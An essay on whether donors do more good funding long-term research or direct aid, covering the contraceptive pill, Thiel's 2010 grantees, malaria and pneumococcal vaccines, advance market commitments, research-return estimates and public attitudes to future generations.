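Katharine McCormick had a biology degree from MIT and gained control of a farm machinery fortune after her husband died in 1947. In June 1953, aged 77, she visited the biologist Gregory Pincus at his small laboratory in Massachusetts and wrote him a cheque. PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)* gives the amount as $40,000, and HistoryNet as $20,000. She then gave $150,000 to $180,000 a year, more than $2 million in total (about $20 million in today's money), according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning Birth Control*. The pill went on sale as a contraceptive in 1960.

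PBS says that the government, medical institutions and drug companies wanted nothing to do with contraceptive research in the 1950s, but Philanthropy Roundtable overstates McCormick's role when it calls her the "sole and entire funder" of the work. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Gregory Goodwin Pincus (1903-1967)* records that Pincus and his colleague Min Chueh Chang had begun testing hormones on rabbits in 1951. The family planning organisation of Margaret Sanger, the campaigner who introduced McCormick to Pincus, was already paying for a small project at their laboratory.

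Drug companies had also made the main ingredients. *A detailed review of pharmacokinetics/pharmacodynamics of progestogens in oral contraception* describes how chemists at Syntex and Searle each produced a suitable synthetic hormone in 1951. Searle's went into the first pill. By 1956 the British firm ICI was considering entering the field, according to *Tamoxifen from Failed Contraceptive Pill to Best-Selling Breast Cancer Medicine*.

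It's hard to believe that the world would have waited decades for a pill without McCormick, since both hormones were available and another large firm was taking an interest. She paid to develop the hormones as a contraceptive, a step that firms were avoiding when 30 American states still had laws against selling one. Syntex's hormone reached the market in a rival pill in 1962, two years after Searle's. That doesn't prove McCormick sped up the pill by only two years, because Searle had already taken the risk of a public outcry. My best estimate from these dates is a speed-up of a few years, but there is no way to test it.

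The pill is a better argument for funding neglected work than slow work. It took seven years from the first cheque, so it doesn't count as long-horizon technology. McCormick turned down Sanger's suggestion that she spread her money among universities, because she wanted a product in her own lifetime. Other funders stayed away because contraception was controversial and often illegal. Donors should look for work that is neglected for reasons like these, which had no bearing on whether the research would succeed.

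McCormick constantly urged the researchers to go faster, and her hurry also did harm. Philanthropy Roundtable says that the researchers ran trials on women without their knowledge or consent. By its account, Pincus declared the pill a success after trying the hormones on roughly 60 women, none of whom had taken them for more than a year. Any estimate of what the speed-up was worth should subtract the harm to those women.

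### The failures that nobody lists

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, lists the pill among philanthropy's successes, alongside *Sesame Street*. Such lists show that a gift can have enormous effects, but not how often this happens, because whoever writes the list already knows which projects worked. A list of ten successes would look the same whether donors had made 100 bold gifts in the twentieth century or 10,000.

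Some of the Rockefeller philanthropies' farm projects failed. In the 1920s one of the philanthropies put up as much as $100,000 for Fairway Farms, a scheme to help tenant farmers in Montana buy land. Bad weather, unreliable funding and the farm depression ruined it, and in 1937 the foundation gave away the debts it could not collect. In 1935 the foundation began a rural development programme in China with $1 million for the first year, about five times what it later spent on the Mexican laboratory. Japan invaded in 1937, and by 1939 the council running the programme was inactive.

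Even these failures are hard to judge, because a generous historian can find some legacy in almost any project. The Rockefeller Foundation notes that Fairway Farms produced useful findings about farm size and machinery, and that the ideas behind the Chinese programme influenced a later, successful one in Taiwan.

Case histories also rarely separate what a donor contributed from what everyone else did. Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* says that its staff found few in-depth case studies of this question and began to commission some. A fairer test would follow a group of projects picked before anyone knew how they would turn out.

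### The eight organisations after 2010

The eight projects from Thiel's 2010 event form a group that nobody chose with hindsight. The group is small, and sixteen years is a short time to judge projects that Thiel was willing to support for centuries.

| Organisation | Aim in 2010 | Who mainly funds its field now |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | Build materials and machines molecule by molecule | Governments, universities, and chip and materials firms |
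| Humanity+ | Promote technology that extends human abilities | Investors, for example in brain implants |
| Santa Fe Institute | Find common patterns in complex systems such as cities and economies | Governments, universities and donors |
| Seasteading Institute | Found self-governing communities on the ocean | A few enthusiasts and investors |
| SENS Foundation | Repair the bodily damage that causes ageing | Governments, drug firms and very rich investors |
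| Singularity Institute | Make future machine intelligence safe | Donors and AI companies |
| Singularity University | Teach leaders about fast-changing technology | Paying customers |
| X Prize Foundation | Offer prizes for solving technical problems | Companies and rich sponsors |

The Seasteading Institute has the worst record so far. It started in 2008 with $500,000 from Thiel. In 2017 it reached a preliminary agreement with French Polynesia to develop a floating community, but the plan collapsed the next year after local opposition, and there is still no self-governing community at sea. Thiel told the *New York Times* in 2017 that seasteading was not quite feasible from an engineering standpoint, and Patri Friedman went on to run a fund that invests in new cities on land.

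Singularity University became a for-profit company within a few years of the event. It sells courses to executives and raised $32 million from investors in 2018, so this was work that a market would pay for. Humanity+ has kept up its conferences and publications, but it is hard to name a technology that exists because of them. Brain implants, the invention closest to its hopes, have come from university laboratories and companies such as Elon Musk's Neuralink, which raised $650 million in a single round in 2025.

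The Santa Fe Institute was well established in 2010, with a budget of roughly $10 million a year, and has continued to publish respected research on subjects like how cities change as they grow. Its donors were never really funding one particular technology. If donations have diminishing returns, a guest's $1,000 would also have mattered less there than at a group with hardly any money.

Nobody has built the general-purpose molecular factories that the Foresight Institute hoped for, but the institute has been excellent at picking scientists. It gave prizes to David Baker in 2004 and Fraser Stoddart in 2007, and both later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, Baker for designing proteins and Stoddart for molecular machines. However, universities, governments and much larger foundations had paid for their research. Foresight now also gives grants for work on AI safety, ageing and the brain.

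The X Prize Foundation has had a mixed record, and one of its prizes is a warning to donors. In 2010, Xconomy listed cheaper sequencing of the human genome among the foundation's goals, and the foundation was offering $10 million for it. The foundation cancelled the prize in 2013 because companies were already cutting the cost without the competition's help. If it had awarded the prize, it could have claimed credit for a revolution in genetics that was happening anyway.

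Another of its prizes, $30 million for landing a privately funded robot on the moon, expired in 2018 without a winner. A smaller prize, $1.4 million for better equipment to clean up oil spills, worked well. The foundation offered it after the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico, and in 2011 the winning team collected oil more than three times as fast as the industry's previous best. The foundation has since attracted far larger sponsors, including Musk, who provided $100 million through his own foundation for prizes in carbon removal.

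### Research on ageing

The SENS Foundation took in a few million dollars a year for most of the 2010s. It paid for laboratory research that other funders considered too speculative, such as moving copies of two vulnerable genes from the energy-producing mitochondria to the better-protected nucleus. Its scientists got this to work in human cells in 2016. Some of its projects became companies, and one of them, Cyclarity, took a drug for clogged arteries into human trials. In 2021 the foundation dismissed its best-known founder, Aubrey de Grey, after he interfered with an investigation into complaints of sexual harassment. It merged with another charity in 2024. No treatment that reverses human ageing has reached patients.

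The field around the SENS Foundation grew enormously. Google founded an ageing research company, Calico, in 2013, and Altos Labs started in 2022 with $3 billion, hundreds of times the foundation's yearly income. The foundation had picked a neglected field that others later took up, but it is much less clear whether it helped persuade them. Altos is built around cellular reprogramming, a way of returning old cells to a younger state. This method grew out of a Japanese discovery in 2006 and was not part of the original SENS plan.

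### The Singularity Institute's unwanted success

The Singularity Institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, probably had the most influence of the eight. Its researchers were among the first to treat the control of superhuman AI as a technical problem, and some of the people who now fund or work on AI safety first learned about the subject from its writing. Its income also grew, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded it $7.7 million over two years. The field as a whole now receives far more.

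The institute has not succeeded by its own standard. Its leaders concluded that research on making AI safe was moving too slowly, and by 2024 they had shifted most of their effort to campaigning for governments to stop the development of superhuman AI.

Donations to the institute may also have helped to speed up the development of AI. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, met Thiel through the institute's annual conference in 2010, and he became one of their first investors. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, partly by helping DeepMind to get funding and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the claim is plausible. A donor who gave to the institute to make AI safer might have contributed both to safety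 and to faster development, and the harm from faster development could outweigh the safety benefit.

### Would one success justify the other seven?

The guest from Benetech thought that one "home run" would justify funding all eight groups. If all 200 guests had given the full $8,000 and Thiel's foundation had matched them, the groups would have shared $3.2 million. At around $4,000 per life, bed nets would have saved about 800 people for the same money, so the home run would have to do at least that much good.

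About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a therapy for ageing will one day postpone 1 percent of those deaths, or 600,000 a year. Having it 12 hours sooner would postpone about 800 deaths. But bed nets mostly save small children, who might live another 60 years, while the therapy might give an old person five. Counting years of life, the gifts would have to bring the therapy forward by about six days, rather than 12 hours, to match the nets. If the gifts had only a one in ten chance of making any difference, they would have to bring it forward by about two months.

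Hits-based giving appeals to people because that can sound easier than it is. The SENS Foundation's share of the $3.2 million would have been $400,000. If researchers are spending $1 billion a year on the therapy by the time they are close to finishing it, they will spend $400,000 every three and a half hours. The gift could therefore match the nets only if it attracted other funders early or kept work going on an idea that everyone else had dropped.

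One large success among the eight would therefore vindicate the bet only if the donors had brought it forward and it was a change for the better. AI clearly became important, but it fails or may fail both tests. Ageing research passes the second test and could still pass the first.

Nobody could detect a speed-up of six days, or even two months, in the history of a whole field. The Benetech guest recognized part of this difficulty in 2010, when he wrote that any change on such a scale would need "far more groups helping make it happen". If ten funders each contribute something essential and each claims the whole benefit, their claims add up to ten times the actual benefit. Splitting the credit by money spent avoids this, but it gives almost nothing to a small early donor whose gift persuaded the rest. For the same reason, the lack of a major success after sixteen years doesn't show that Thiel's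 bet was a bad one when he made it.

### Malaria vaccines

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. A vaccine therefore meets a present need, but developing one took decades. Scientists at the company that became GSK created the first successful vaccine, RTS,S, in 1987, working with US Army researchers who wanted to protect soldiers. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommended it for children in 2021, 34 years later.

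GSK had little hope of making much money from a malaria vaccine for children in poor countries. From 2001 the Gates Foundation shared the cost of testing GSK's vaccine in these children, through the nonprofit PATH. By the middle of the 2010s the foundation had put in more than $200 million and GSK more than $350 million. The last large trial enrolled over 15,000 babies and children in seven African countries. Among children who got their first dose at 5 to 17 months old, four doses prevented about 36 percent of malaria cases over four years.

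The WHO then wanted to see how the vaccine worked in ordinary clinics, so Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began pilot programmes in 2019. Deaths among children old enough to receive it fell by about 13 percent. A second vaccine, R21, came from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, and the WHO recommended it in 2023. R21 costs only $2 to $4 a dose. It targets the same protein on the malaria parasite as RTS,S, so the work on RTS,S probably helped R21.

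Without the Gates Foundation, the trials in children would probably have been slower or smaller, though the US and European governments also paid for malaria research. This looks like a good case for funding long-term technology, although both the long wait and the patients' poverty deterred firms.

The same history also gives donors a strong reason to fund bed nets. Researchers at Oxford's Malaria Atlas Project estimated in 2015 that malaria control had prevented 663 million cases in Africa since 2000, and that nets accounted for about two-thirds of them. A donor who had put everything into the vaccine in 2000 would have left children without that protection for two decades. But insecticide-treated nets were themselves experimental in the 1980s, and before anyone could recommend them, someone had to fund large trials to find out whether they saved lives.

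### Promising to buy a vaccine

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to pay for any product that meets a set standard, and keep their money if nobody makes one. Grants, by contrast, pay for research whether or not it works. The Center for Global Development calls grants "push" funding and such commitments "pull" funding, and thinks pull funding works best when donors know what they need but not who is most likely to invent it.

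The promise has to be binding because once a company has spent the money to build its factory, a large buyer can push the price down until it barely covers the cost of making each dose. Companies that expect this won't build the factory. A contract signed beforehand removes much of the risk, provided that companies trust the donors to pay.

Five governments and the Gates Foundation launched the first large advance market commitment in 2009, promising $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Bank held the money in trust. A company that agreed to supply poor countries for ten years received $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of its doses and no more than $3.50 for the rest. Each company's share of the fund depended on how much of the annual target of 200 million doses it promised to supply, so a company offering 30 million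 doses a year could collect 15 percent, or $225 million.

By 2020 the vaccines had reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives, according to CGD. Dividing $1.5 billion by 700,000 gives about $2,100 per life, roughly half the cost of saving a life with bed nets. This leaves out the ordinary price of the doses, which other aid and the countries themselves covered. It also assumes that none of the children would have received the vaccine without the commitment. If the commitment was responsible for half of the lives saved, the figure would be about $4,300.

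The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder tried to estimate the effect of the donors' commitment by comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average about five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. The commitment may not explain the whole gap, because the vaccines differ in other ways, including supply problems that slowed the rotavirus one.

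The Gates Foundation contributed $50 million of the $1.5 billion and governments provided the rest, which is why CGD describes donations like this as catalytic. Based on its share of the money, the foundation could claim credit for about 23,000 of the 700,000 lives saved. It deserves credit for more if the governments would not have joined without it, and for fewer if they would have paid the extra $50 million themselves.

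This success is weaker evidence about long-term technology than it first appears, because donors didn't have to persuade companies to start twenty years of uncertain research. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale in the United States since 2000, and two better ones were nearly ready when the commitment began. Donors used the money to persuade companies to make more doses and sell them cheaply to poor countries.

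Frontier, a group of companies led by Stripe, is a better test of that. It has promised $1.8 billion for permanently removing carbon dioxide from the air, which nobody can yet do cheaply on a large scale. Most of the removal it has ordered has not happened yet. Start-ups in this field also need money to build their first plants, and a promise of payment on delivery helps only if a bank or investor will lend against it. Few other such commitments exist, which CGD attributes to the large sums involved, the time it takes to design the contracts and the shortage of institutions that can run them.

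## Estimates comparing research with direct aid

The malaria and pneumococcal vaccines compare well with bed nets, but both came from research that succeeded. A donor considering funding research in general needs an estimate that includes failed projects and uses the same units as estimates for bed nets or cash transfers.

### Putting income and health on one scale

To compare research with direct aid, an analyst gives more weight to income gains for poorer people, puts a value on health gains, and divides the total by the cost.

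The usual assumption is that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so a 10 percent rise does the same amount of good whoever gets it. Suppose a donor gives $50 to someone who lives on $500 a year, and another $50 to someone who earns $50,000. Their gains in welfare are:

- ln(550 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.095
- ln(50,050 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 0.001

The first gift does about 95 times as much good as the second. The ratio approaches 100 as the gifts get smaller, because the good done by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, and the first recipient's income is one-hundredth of the second's.

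Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, built a scale on the assumption that the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. Giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 scores 1X, so giving $1 to someone who earns $500 scores 100X. A year of healthy life counts as much as raising 200 people's incomes by 1 percent for a year, or giving $1 each to 100,000 people who earn $50,000. A health programme that saves a healthy year for $100 therefore scores 1,000X.

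These weights are partly moral judgements. GiveWell bases its own on surveys of donors, staff and people in Kenya and Ghana, and thinks reasonable people could disagree with them. Using a logarithm is also a choice. One could instead assume that a dollar does the same good at every income, or that the good it does falls with the square of income, in which case a dollar would do 10,000 times as much good for the person on $500 as for the person on $50,000.

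### The return on research

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that the United States stops all research and development for one year and then carries on where it left off. Income per person normally grows by 1.8 percent a year. If research causes all of that growth, Americans would be 1.8 percent poorer in every later year than they would have been. The country would save 2.7 percent of one year's income, which is what it spends on research. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the benefit of each dollar of research is:

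(0.018 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.027 ≈ $13.30

This method counts failed projects, because the 2.7 percent includes their cost. It also counts spillovers within the country without anyone having to trace them.

The assumption that research causes all growth is generous. If new ideas are useful only once firms have built them into new machines, the machines are part of the cost, and the return falls to between $4 and $5.30. A 20-year wait for the benefits would reduce the original $13.30 to $4.90. But official growth figures miss some improvements in products and leave out most of the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers give about $5 as a conservative estimate, and think that reasonable allowances for health or mismeasured growth could raise it to $10 or even $20.

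Jones and Summers add up the dollars that research returns without accounting for who receives them. If the beneficiaries earn about $50,000 a year, research scores between 5X and 20X, well below the 100X for giving cash to someone living on $500 a year. Research easily beats cash if a dollar counts the same for everyone, so weighting by income can reverse the ranking on its own.

The calculation also leaves out people in poor countries who eventually use American inventions. Davidson (2022) includes them in an estimate for Open Philanthropy, *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, which starts with a simple example. The world spends $2 trillion a year on research and development, and productivity in the leading economies grows by 1 percent a year. An extra $20 billion is 1 percent more research, so it raises everyone's income by an extra 0.01 percent. If 8 billion people benefit for 50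 years, that does as much good as raising 400 million people's incomes by 10 percent for one year. Giving $50 each to 400 million people who live on $500 a year would also cost $20 billion and raise their incomes by 10 percent, so in this example research and cash do equal good.

Davidson then makes the example more realistic. The three largest simple adjustments are:

- Research gets credit for only 40 percent of productivity growth, because businesses also improve in other ways.
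- Some inventions never reach poor countries, so the world gets only 70 percent of the gain.
- Higher productivity lets people buy more and better machines, which raises the benefit by half.

Multiplying 0.4, 0.7 and 1.5 gives 0.42. The other changes nearly cancel out. Davidson counts benefits for longer than 50 years and expects the population to grow, but also assumes that ideas are getting harder to find. Each time productivity doubles, the next idea takes about five times as much work. Extra research today uses up some of the easier ideas, so its percentage effect on incomes fades over time.

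The final score for research is 45X, less than half the score for cash and 4.5 percent of the 1,000X that Open Philanthropy then required of its global health and wellbeing grants.

Davidson thinks research was a much better cause in the past, when it was more neglected. Research's share of the economy was 36 to 96 times smaller in 1800 than it is today. Early successes also persuaded people to do more research, and better farming allowed larger populations, which included more inventors. Davidson roughly estimates that the same amount of research could have done hundreds of times as much good then. This supports premise 4, that an extra dollar does more good where less has been spent, but it also suggests that research in general lost most of that advantage long ago.

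### Subtracting the dangers

Davidson's 45X estimate leaves out the harm that research can do. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2023, revised May 2024) adds the health benefits of science and one of its main dangers, that advances in biology will let small groups engineer deadly viruses. It uses the same scale as Davidson's estimate.

Clancy also imagines stopping science for a year. It takes about 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for the technology to reach the average person, so the average person wouldn't notice the loss for 74 years. Economic growth would then slow from 1 percent to 0.75 percent for one year, and progress in health would fall behind by about seven months. Before accounting for any dangers, science scores 69X in Clancy's preferred model. Higher incomes account for 39X, better health for 25X, and the combination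 of the two for the rest.

Clancy estimates the danger from a forecasting tournament in which specialists debated with "superforecasters", people who had done well in earlier competitions. Their forecasts imply that the dangerous period will begin around 2038, and more science would bring it forward. The superforecasters' answers imply that engineered pandemics would then add 0.0021 percentage points to each person's yearly risk of death, which lowers the score for science only to 68X. The biosecurity specialists' answers imply an extra 0.0385 points, which lowers it to 48X. The harm would cancel the benefits only if these pandemics killed about as many people every year as Covid did in 2021.

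Accounting for extinction risk changes this result. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 4,400 during the dangerous period, and the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 625,000. Clancy estimates that faster science would do more harm than good if the long-run future were worth more than about 95 years of the world's present welfare on the specialists' forecasts, or about 19,000 years on the superforecasters'.

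Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future, in which humans stay on Earth for about a million years, is far above both figures. A longtermist who accepts that estimate should oppose speeding up science in general, unless it also produces defences that shorten the dangerous period. Clancy considers that possible and leans towards the superforecasters' estimates. However, only 14 biosecurity specialists took part, and nobody can check either group's extinction forecasts.

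### What would make research win

Clancy's simpler model gives science a score of 331X, more than three times the basic score for cash. It assumes that science keeps reducing death rates at the same pace forever, and it fully counts the welfare of the additional children born to people who survive as a result. The preferred model assumes that health gains get smaller and that the number of births stays the same. A donor who values bringing more people into existence could therefore rank research above cash under otherwise similar assumptions.

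Davidson also tried scenarios in which new ideas keep driving growth, either because they stop getting harder to find or because the population keeps growing. The return on research was then up to seven times higher, or about 315X. It could be more than 100 times higher if research today brought forward a technology, such as advanced AI, that made later research much faster. But if today's research does not change when AI arrives, it is worth less, because AI will soon find many of the same ideas. Davidson also notes that Open Philanthropy considered reducing the risks of such a technology more useful than speeding it up.

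A forum post, *A response to OpenPhil's R&D model*, multiplies Davidson's estimate by seven for a more optimistic scenario, by two for the help that research gives to entrepreneurs, and by three for gains hidden by the depletion of natural resources. This raises the estimate for research to about 1,900X. Each adjustment has some logic, but multiplying three favourable guesses and no unfavourable ones can make almost any option look good.

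Expecting rapid change can also make research look worse. Clancy assumes a 2 percent chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, mostly because of AI. At that rate, a benefit 74 years away keeps 22 percent of its value. At 5 percent a year, it would keep only about 2 percent. The dangers would shrink less because they begin much sooner than the benefits. On the specialists' forecasts, the net value of research could then become negative even without counting extinction.

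### Newer estimates for direct aid

Estimates of how much good cash gifts do have risen a lot since Davidson's report. Davidson's 100X counts only the immediate rise in the recipient's income, and he thought the charity GiveDirectly did somewhat better than that. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) estimates that GiveDirectly's gifts of about $1,000 per household do three to four times as much good as GiveWell had previously thought. In the worked example for Rwanda, $1 million reaches about 3,300 people, and the recipients' own higher spending accounts for about half of the benefit. A third comes from neighbours who earn more when the recipients spend their money, and most of the rest comes from fewer child deaths and other improvements.

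GiveWell used to measure other programmes against GiveDirectly's. It now uses a fixed benchmark, the good done by giving cash to someone who lives on $2.15 a day, counting only what that person can buy. GiveWell values each dollar given this way at about 0.003 doublings of a person's yearly spending, or roughly 100X on Open Philanthropy's scale. GiveDirectly's programme is at three to four times the benchmark, or about 300X to 400X.

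GiveWell's leading charities score even higher. GiveWell estimates that between 2022 and 2024 it cost an average of $5,500 to save a life with bed nets, $4,500 with payments to families who vaccinate their babies, $4,000 with malaria medicine and $3,500 with vitamin A. If each surviving child lives another 60 healthy years, the nets cost about $92 per year of life and the vitamin A about $58, which gives them scores of roughly 1,100X and 1,700X.

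| Use of the money | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| American research, if those who benefit earn about $50,000 (Jones and Summers) | 5–20X |
| Research and development, counting incomes worldwide (Davidson) | 45X |
| Science, counting health and pandemics but not extinction (Clancy) | 48–68X |
| Cash for someone on $500 a year, counting only the recipient's income | 100X |
| GiveDirectly's cash programme (GiveWell) | 300–400X |
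| GiveWell's leading charities (GiveWell) | 1,100–1,700X |

The research scores are averages across a wide range of projects, while GiveWell picked its charities from many candidates. GiveWell's figures are also averages, and the cost per life saved can vary greatly within one programme. In March 2024, GiveWell funded the same malaria medicine programme at about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and at $6,500 in Togo.

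Donors have also lowered the standard a grant must meet. GiveWell now funds programmes that do at least six times as much good as its benchmark, down from eight times in 2025. It estimates that its 2025 grants averaged 16 times the benchmark, well above the minimum. Coefficient Giving halved its own threshold from about 2,000X to 1,000X in July 2026 because it expects donors to have much more money in the coming years (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026).

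The threshold is therefore back where it was when Davidson wrote. It may fall again as more money arrives, but it would have to fall by more than 90% before research in general met it, and cash transfers would meet it long before then.

### The 2026 list of promises

Donors can also choose particular inventions to fund. In August 2026, CGD published a list of advance market commitments and prizes under which donors would pay only if someone delivered the product.

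| Product | Size of the promise | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Antiviral drugs that work against many viruses | About $3.5 billion | More than $1,000 of benefit per dollar |
| Covid vaccine that works against all variants | $4.7–6.4 billion | More than $100 per dollar |
| Tests for sepsis in newborn babies | $60 million | $39 per year of healthy life |
| Sensors for safe drinking water | About $12 million | Less than $200 per year of healthy life |
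| New uses of existing drugs for neglected diseases | $30–50 million per use | Varies by disease |
| New uses of generic drugs for common American diseases | About $1 billion per use | Saves more than it costs |
| Vaccine to reduce methane from livestock | About $700 million | More than $12 per dollar |

The estimates in this table shouldn't be read as a ranking because, as CGD warns, "the underlying analyses monetize different things over different horizons and populations". On Coefficient Giving's scale, the sepsis tests' $39 per healthy year is about 2,600X, but the antivirals' score depends on whose benefits the analysts counted and how they valued them. If they valued a healthy year at $100,000, a return of 1,000 to 1 would mean one healthy year for every $100. The antivirals, which have the most impressive number in the table, would then be worse value than the sepsis tests.

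The evidence also differs. Newborns are dying of sepsis now, so doctors can count the deaths and estimate how many a faster test would prevent. The value of the antivirals depends on how often new pandemics will occur and how many people they will kill.

The list's author runs the Market Shaping Accelerator, which designed the promises, and asks interested donors to get in touch. Fundraising for the sepsis tests and water sensors was already under way in August, but the organisation had never tried to raise money for the antivirals because it thought $3.5 billion was too much to ask for.

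Even if nobody invents the product, donors would need to keep the promised money available, perhaps for many years, and could not spend it on bed nets in the meantime.

### Long odds and large rewards

Donors who practice hits-based giving accept that most of their grants will fail. They multiply the value of success by its probability and fund the project if the result is high enough. Suppose a $10 million research project has a 1 percent chance of saving a million lives. On average, it would save 10,000 lives at $1,000 each, making it more than five times as cost-effective as bed nets, at $5,500 per life saved.

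Now suppose the real chance is 0.1 percent. The cost per life rises to $10,000, and the nets are better. Even if a donor funded 100 such projects and all of them failed, it would be hard to tell whether the donor had been unlucky or had overestimated the chance of success. All 100 would fail about 37 percent of the time if each had a 1 percent chance, and about 90 percent of the time if each had a 0.1 percent chance. Researchers have worked on an HIV vaccine for 40 years without getting one licensed, and it is still unclear whether funding that work was a bad decision or a good one that has not yet produced a vaccine.

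Choosing the projects with the highest estimates makes the problem worse, because many of those estimates will be mistaken. For example, 10 of 1,000 proposals might be worth 10,000X and the rest 10X. If a reviewer wrongly estimates 5 percent of the ordinary projects at 10,000X, about 50 of them join the 10 excellent ones, and a project with that estimate is worth about 1,700X on average. If a good trial reduced the mistakes to 1 percent, the average would rise to about 5,000X.

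A donor should discount a very high estimate, especially one that depends on a small probability nobody has measured. An estimate of 10,000X based on guesses may be no better than one of 1,700X based on trials. Hits-based giving can still make sense, since 1,700X is as good as GiveWell's best charities.

GiveWell also discounts measured results. A trial in Kenya suggested that neighbours of people who received cash gained about 1.8 times as much as the recipients, but GiveWell credits the neighbours with only 60 to 70 percent of the recipients' gain. It halved another result from Kenya, a 45 percent fall in deaths of children under five. Someone estimating the value of an invention that doesn't exist yet has no trial result to start from.

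In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving describes how it and GiveWell each assessed a sample of the other's grants. For GiveWell's grants, which mostly pay for well-tested health programmes, Coefficient Giving's estimates were only 11 percent higher on average. For Coefficient Giving's own grants, many of which support research or changes in policy, its estimates were about three times GiveWell's. In 2022 the gap had been only 27 percent, although different staff had assessed different grants.

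Coefficient Giving suspects that it is slightly biased in favour of its own grants, but it still gave its own researchers' estimates the same weight as GiveWell's lower ones. GiveWell has less trust in these comparisons, saying that estimates for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions".

### Average research and the best project

A research project has to be about 22 times better than Davidson's average to reach 1,000X. Donors could look for such projects by predicting which research will succeed, but there is reason to doubt that many can. Jones and Summers cite a study of a leading venture capital firm, where partners' first scores for new companies barely predicted which would make money. Basic research is probably even harder to predict.

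Donors could also beat the average by picking problems that mostly affect poor people, as Davidson suggests. This doesn't require any special ability to spot good science, because the number of deaths and the patients' incomes are already known. CGD argued for this approach in July 2026, pointing out that there is still no vaccine against Group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 300,000 people a year in poorer countries, mostly by damaging their hearts.

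Suppose a vaccine would prevent half of these deaths and cost $900 million to develop, which is close to one estimate CGD gives for bringing a vaccine to the American market. Spending the same amount on bed nets would save about 164,000 lives. If delivering the vaccine cost nothing, donors would need to make it available about 13 months sooner to save as many.

But delivering the vaccine would also cost money. Vaccinating 72 million children a year at $7 each would cost about $500 million, or $3,400 for each death prevented. That is still less than nets cost per death prevented, but the vaccine would have to arrive nearly three years sooner to make up for the cost of the research as well. At $20 per child, which CGD uses as a cautious figure for new vaccines, delivery alone would cost $9,600 per death prevented. Nets would then save more lives for the same money even if the research were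 free, though this comparison leaves out the nonfatal illness the vaccine would prevent.

Research can also improve direct aid. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026) describes a grant to test new ways of giving cash. GiveWell estimated that the pilots would do four to six times as much good as its benchmark, which is at or below its funding threshold. It funded them mainly because a good result could lead to a much larger programme.

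An estimate for research in general is therefore a poor guide to the value of the best research project, and vice versa. On these models, a donor who funds more research of every kind can expect a return of around 45X to 70X, and would probably do more good by giving cash to poor families. Those averages matter little to a donor considering a particular vaccine or test, who needs to know how many people it would help, how likely it is to work, how much sooner it would arrive and what it would cost to deliver.

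## Public attitudes to the future and the dispute over donors' power

A donor who finds a promising long-term project still has to ask why nobody else is funding it. Other people may care less about those who would benefit, in which case the project could be excellent by the donor's own standards. Or they may care just as much but doubt that money spent now can affect the distant future. If they are right, the donor's money can't affect it either.

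### How far ahead people say they care

In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) surveyed about 500 Americans who roughly matched the population in age, gender, race and politics. Participants rated their moral concern for each of the next 50 generations, counting 25 years as a generation. On average, concern fell to zero at the 28th generation, about 700 years from now. Participants also thought society should consider about 17 generations when making collective decisions, and elected officials about 16 when making laws.

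Another 500 people guessed what the average American would say. They guessed 21 generations for moral concern and 13 for each kind of decision, so they underestimated how far ahead other people look. Law and colleagues think this could help explain why long-term policies are rare, since people are less likely to campaign for a policy if they think few others want it. But 13 generations is 325 years, and few governments plan even 50 years ahead, so the difference between 13 and 16 generations can't explain much of the lack of long-term policies.

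Answers also varied widely around the average of 28. The standard deviation was 21, close to the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 50, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. The measure counts any concern, however slight, so someone who would not give up a dollar for the people of 2700 could still say that they matter a little.

Answers also depend on the wording of the question. In *Measuring intergenerational time preference*, Frederick (2003) gave 401 people different versions of questions about saving present or future lives. Earlier researchers had concluded that the public heavily discounts future lives, but many of Frederick's versions showed no preference for current generations. One reason is that only some wordings make people think about uncertainty. If a survey asks whether to save 100 people today or 200 in a century, a person who chooses the 100 may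 value all the lives equally but doubt that the 200 will be saved.

### Not caring or not believing

The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate these explanations with an experiment on Social Security, the US public pension system. Participants read about a reform that would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now to avoid much larger tax rises and cuts later. Some read that the crisis would otherwise come in 5 years, and others that it would come in 40. Support was nearly 20 percent higher in the 5-year group (Jacobs and Matthews 2013, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*).

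Most of the difference seemed to come from doubt. When Jacobs and Matthews told some participants that the reform was simple bookkeeping and easy to carry out, the delay mattered much less. It mattered only to people with little trust in government, who presumably expected politicians to spend the money on something else. *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), an earlier version of the research, reports that people who trusted the government to use money wisely showed no detectable preference for quick benefits. If people simply cared less about later benefits, trust should not have made so much difference.

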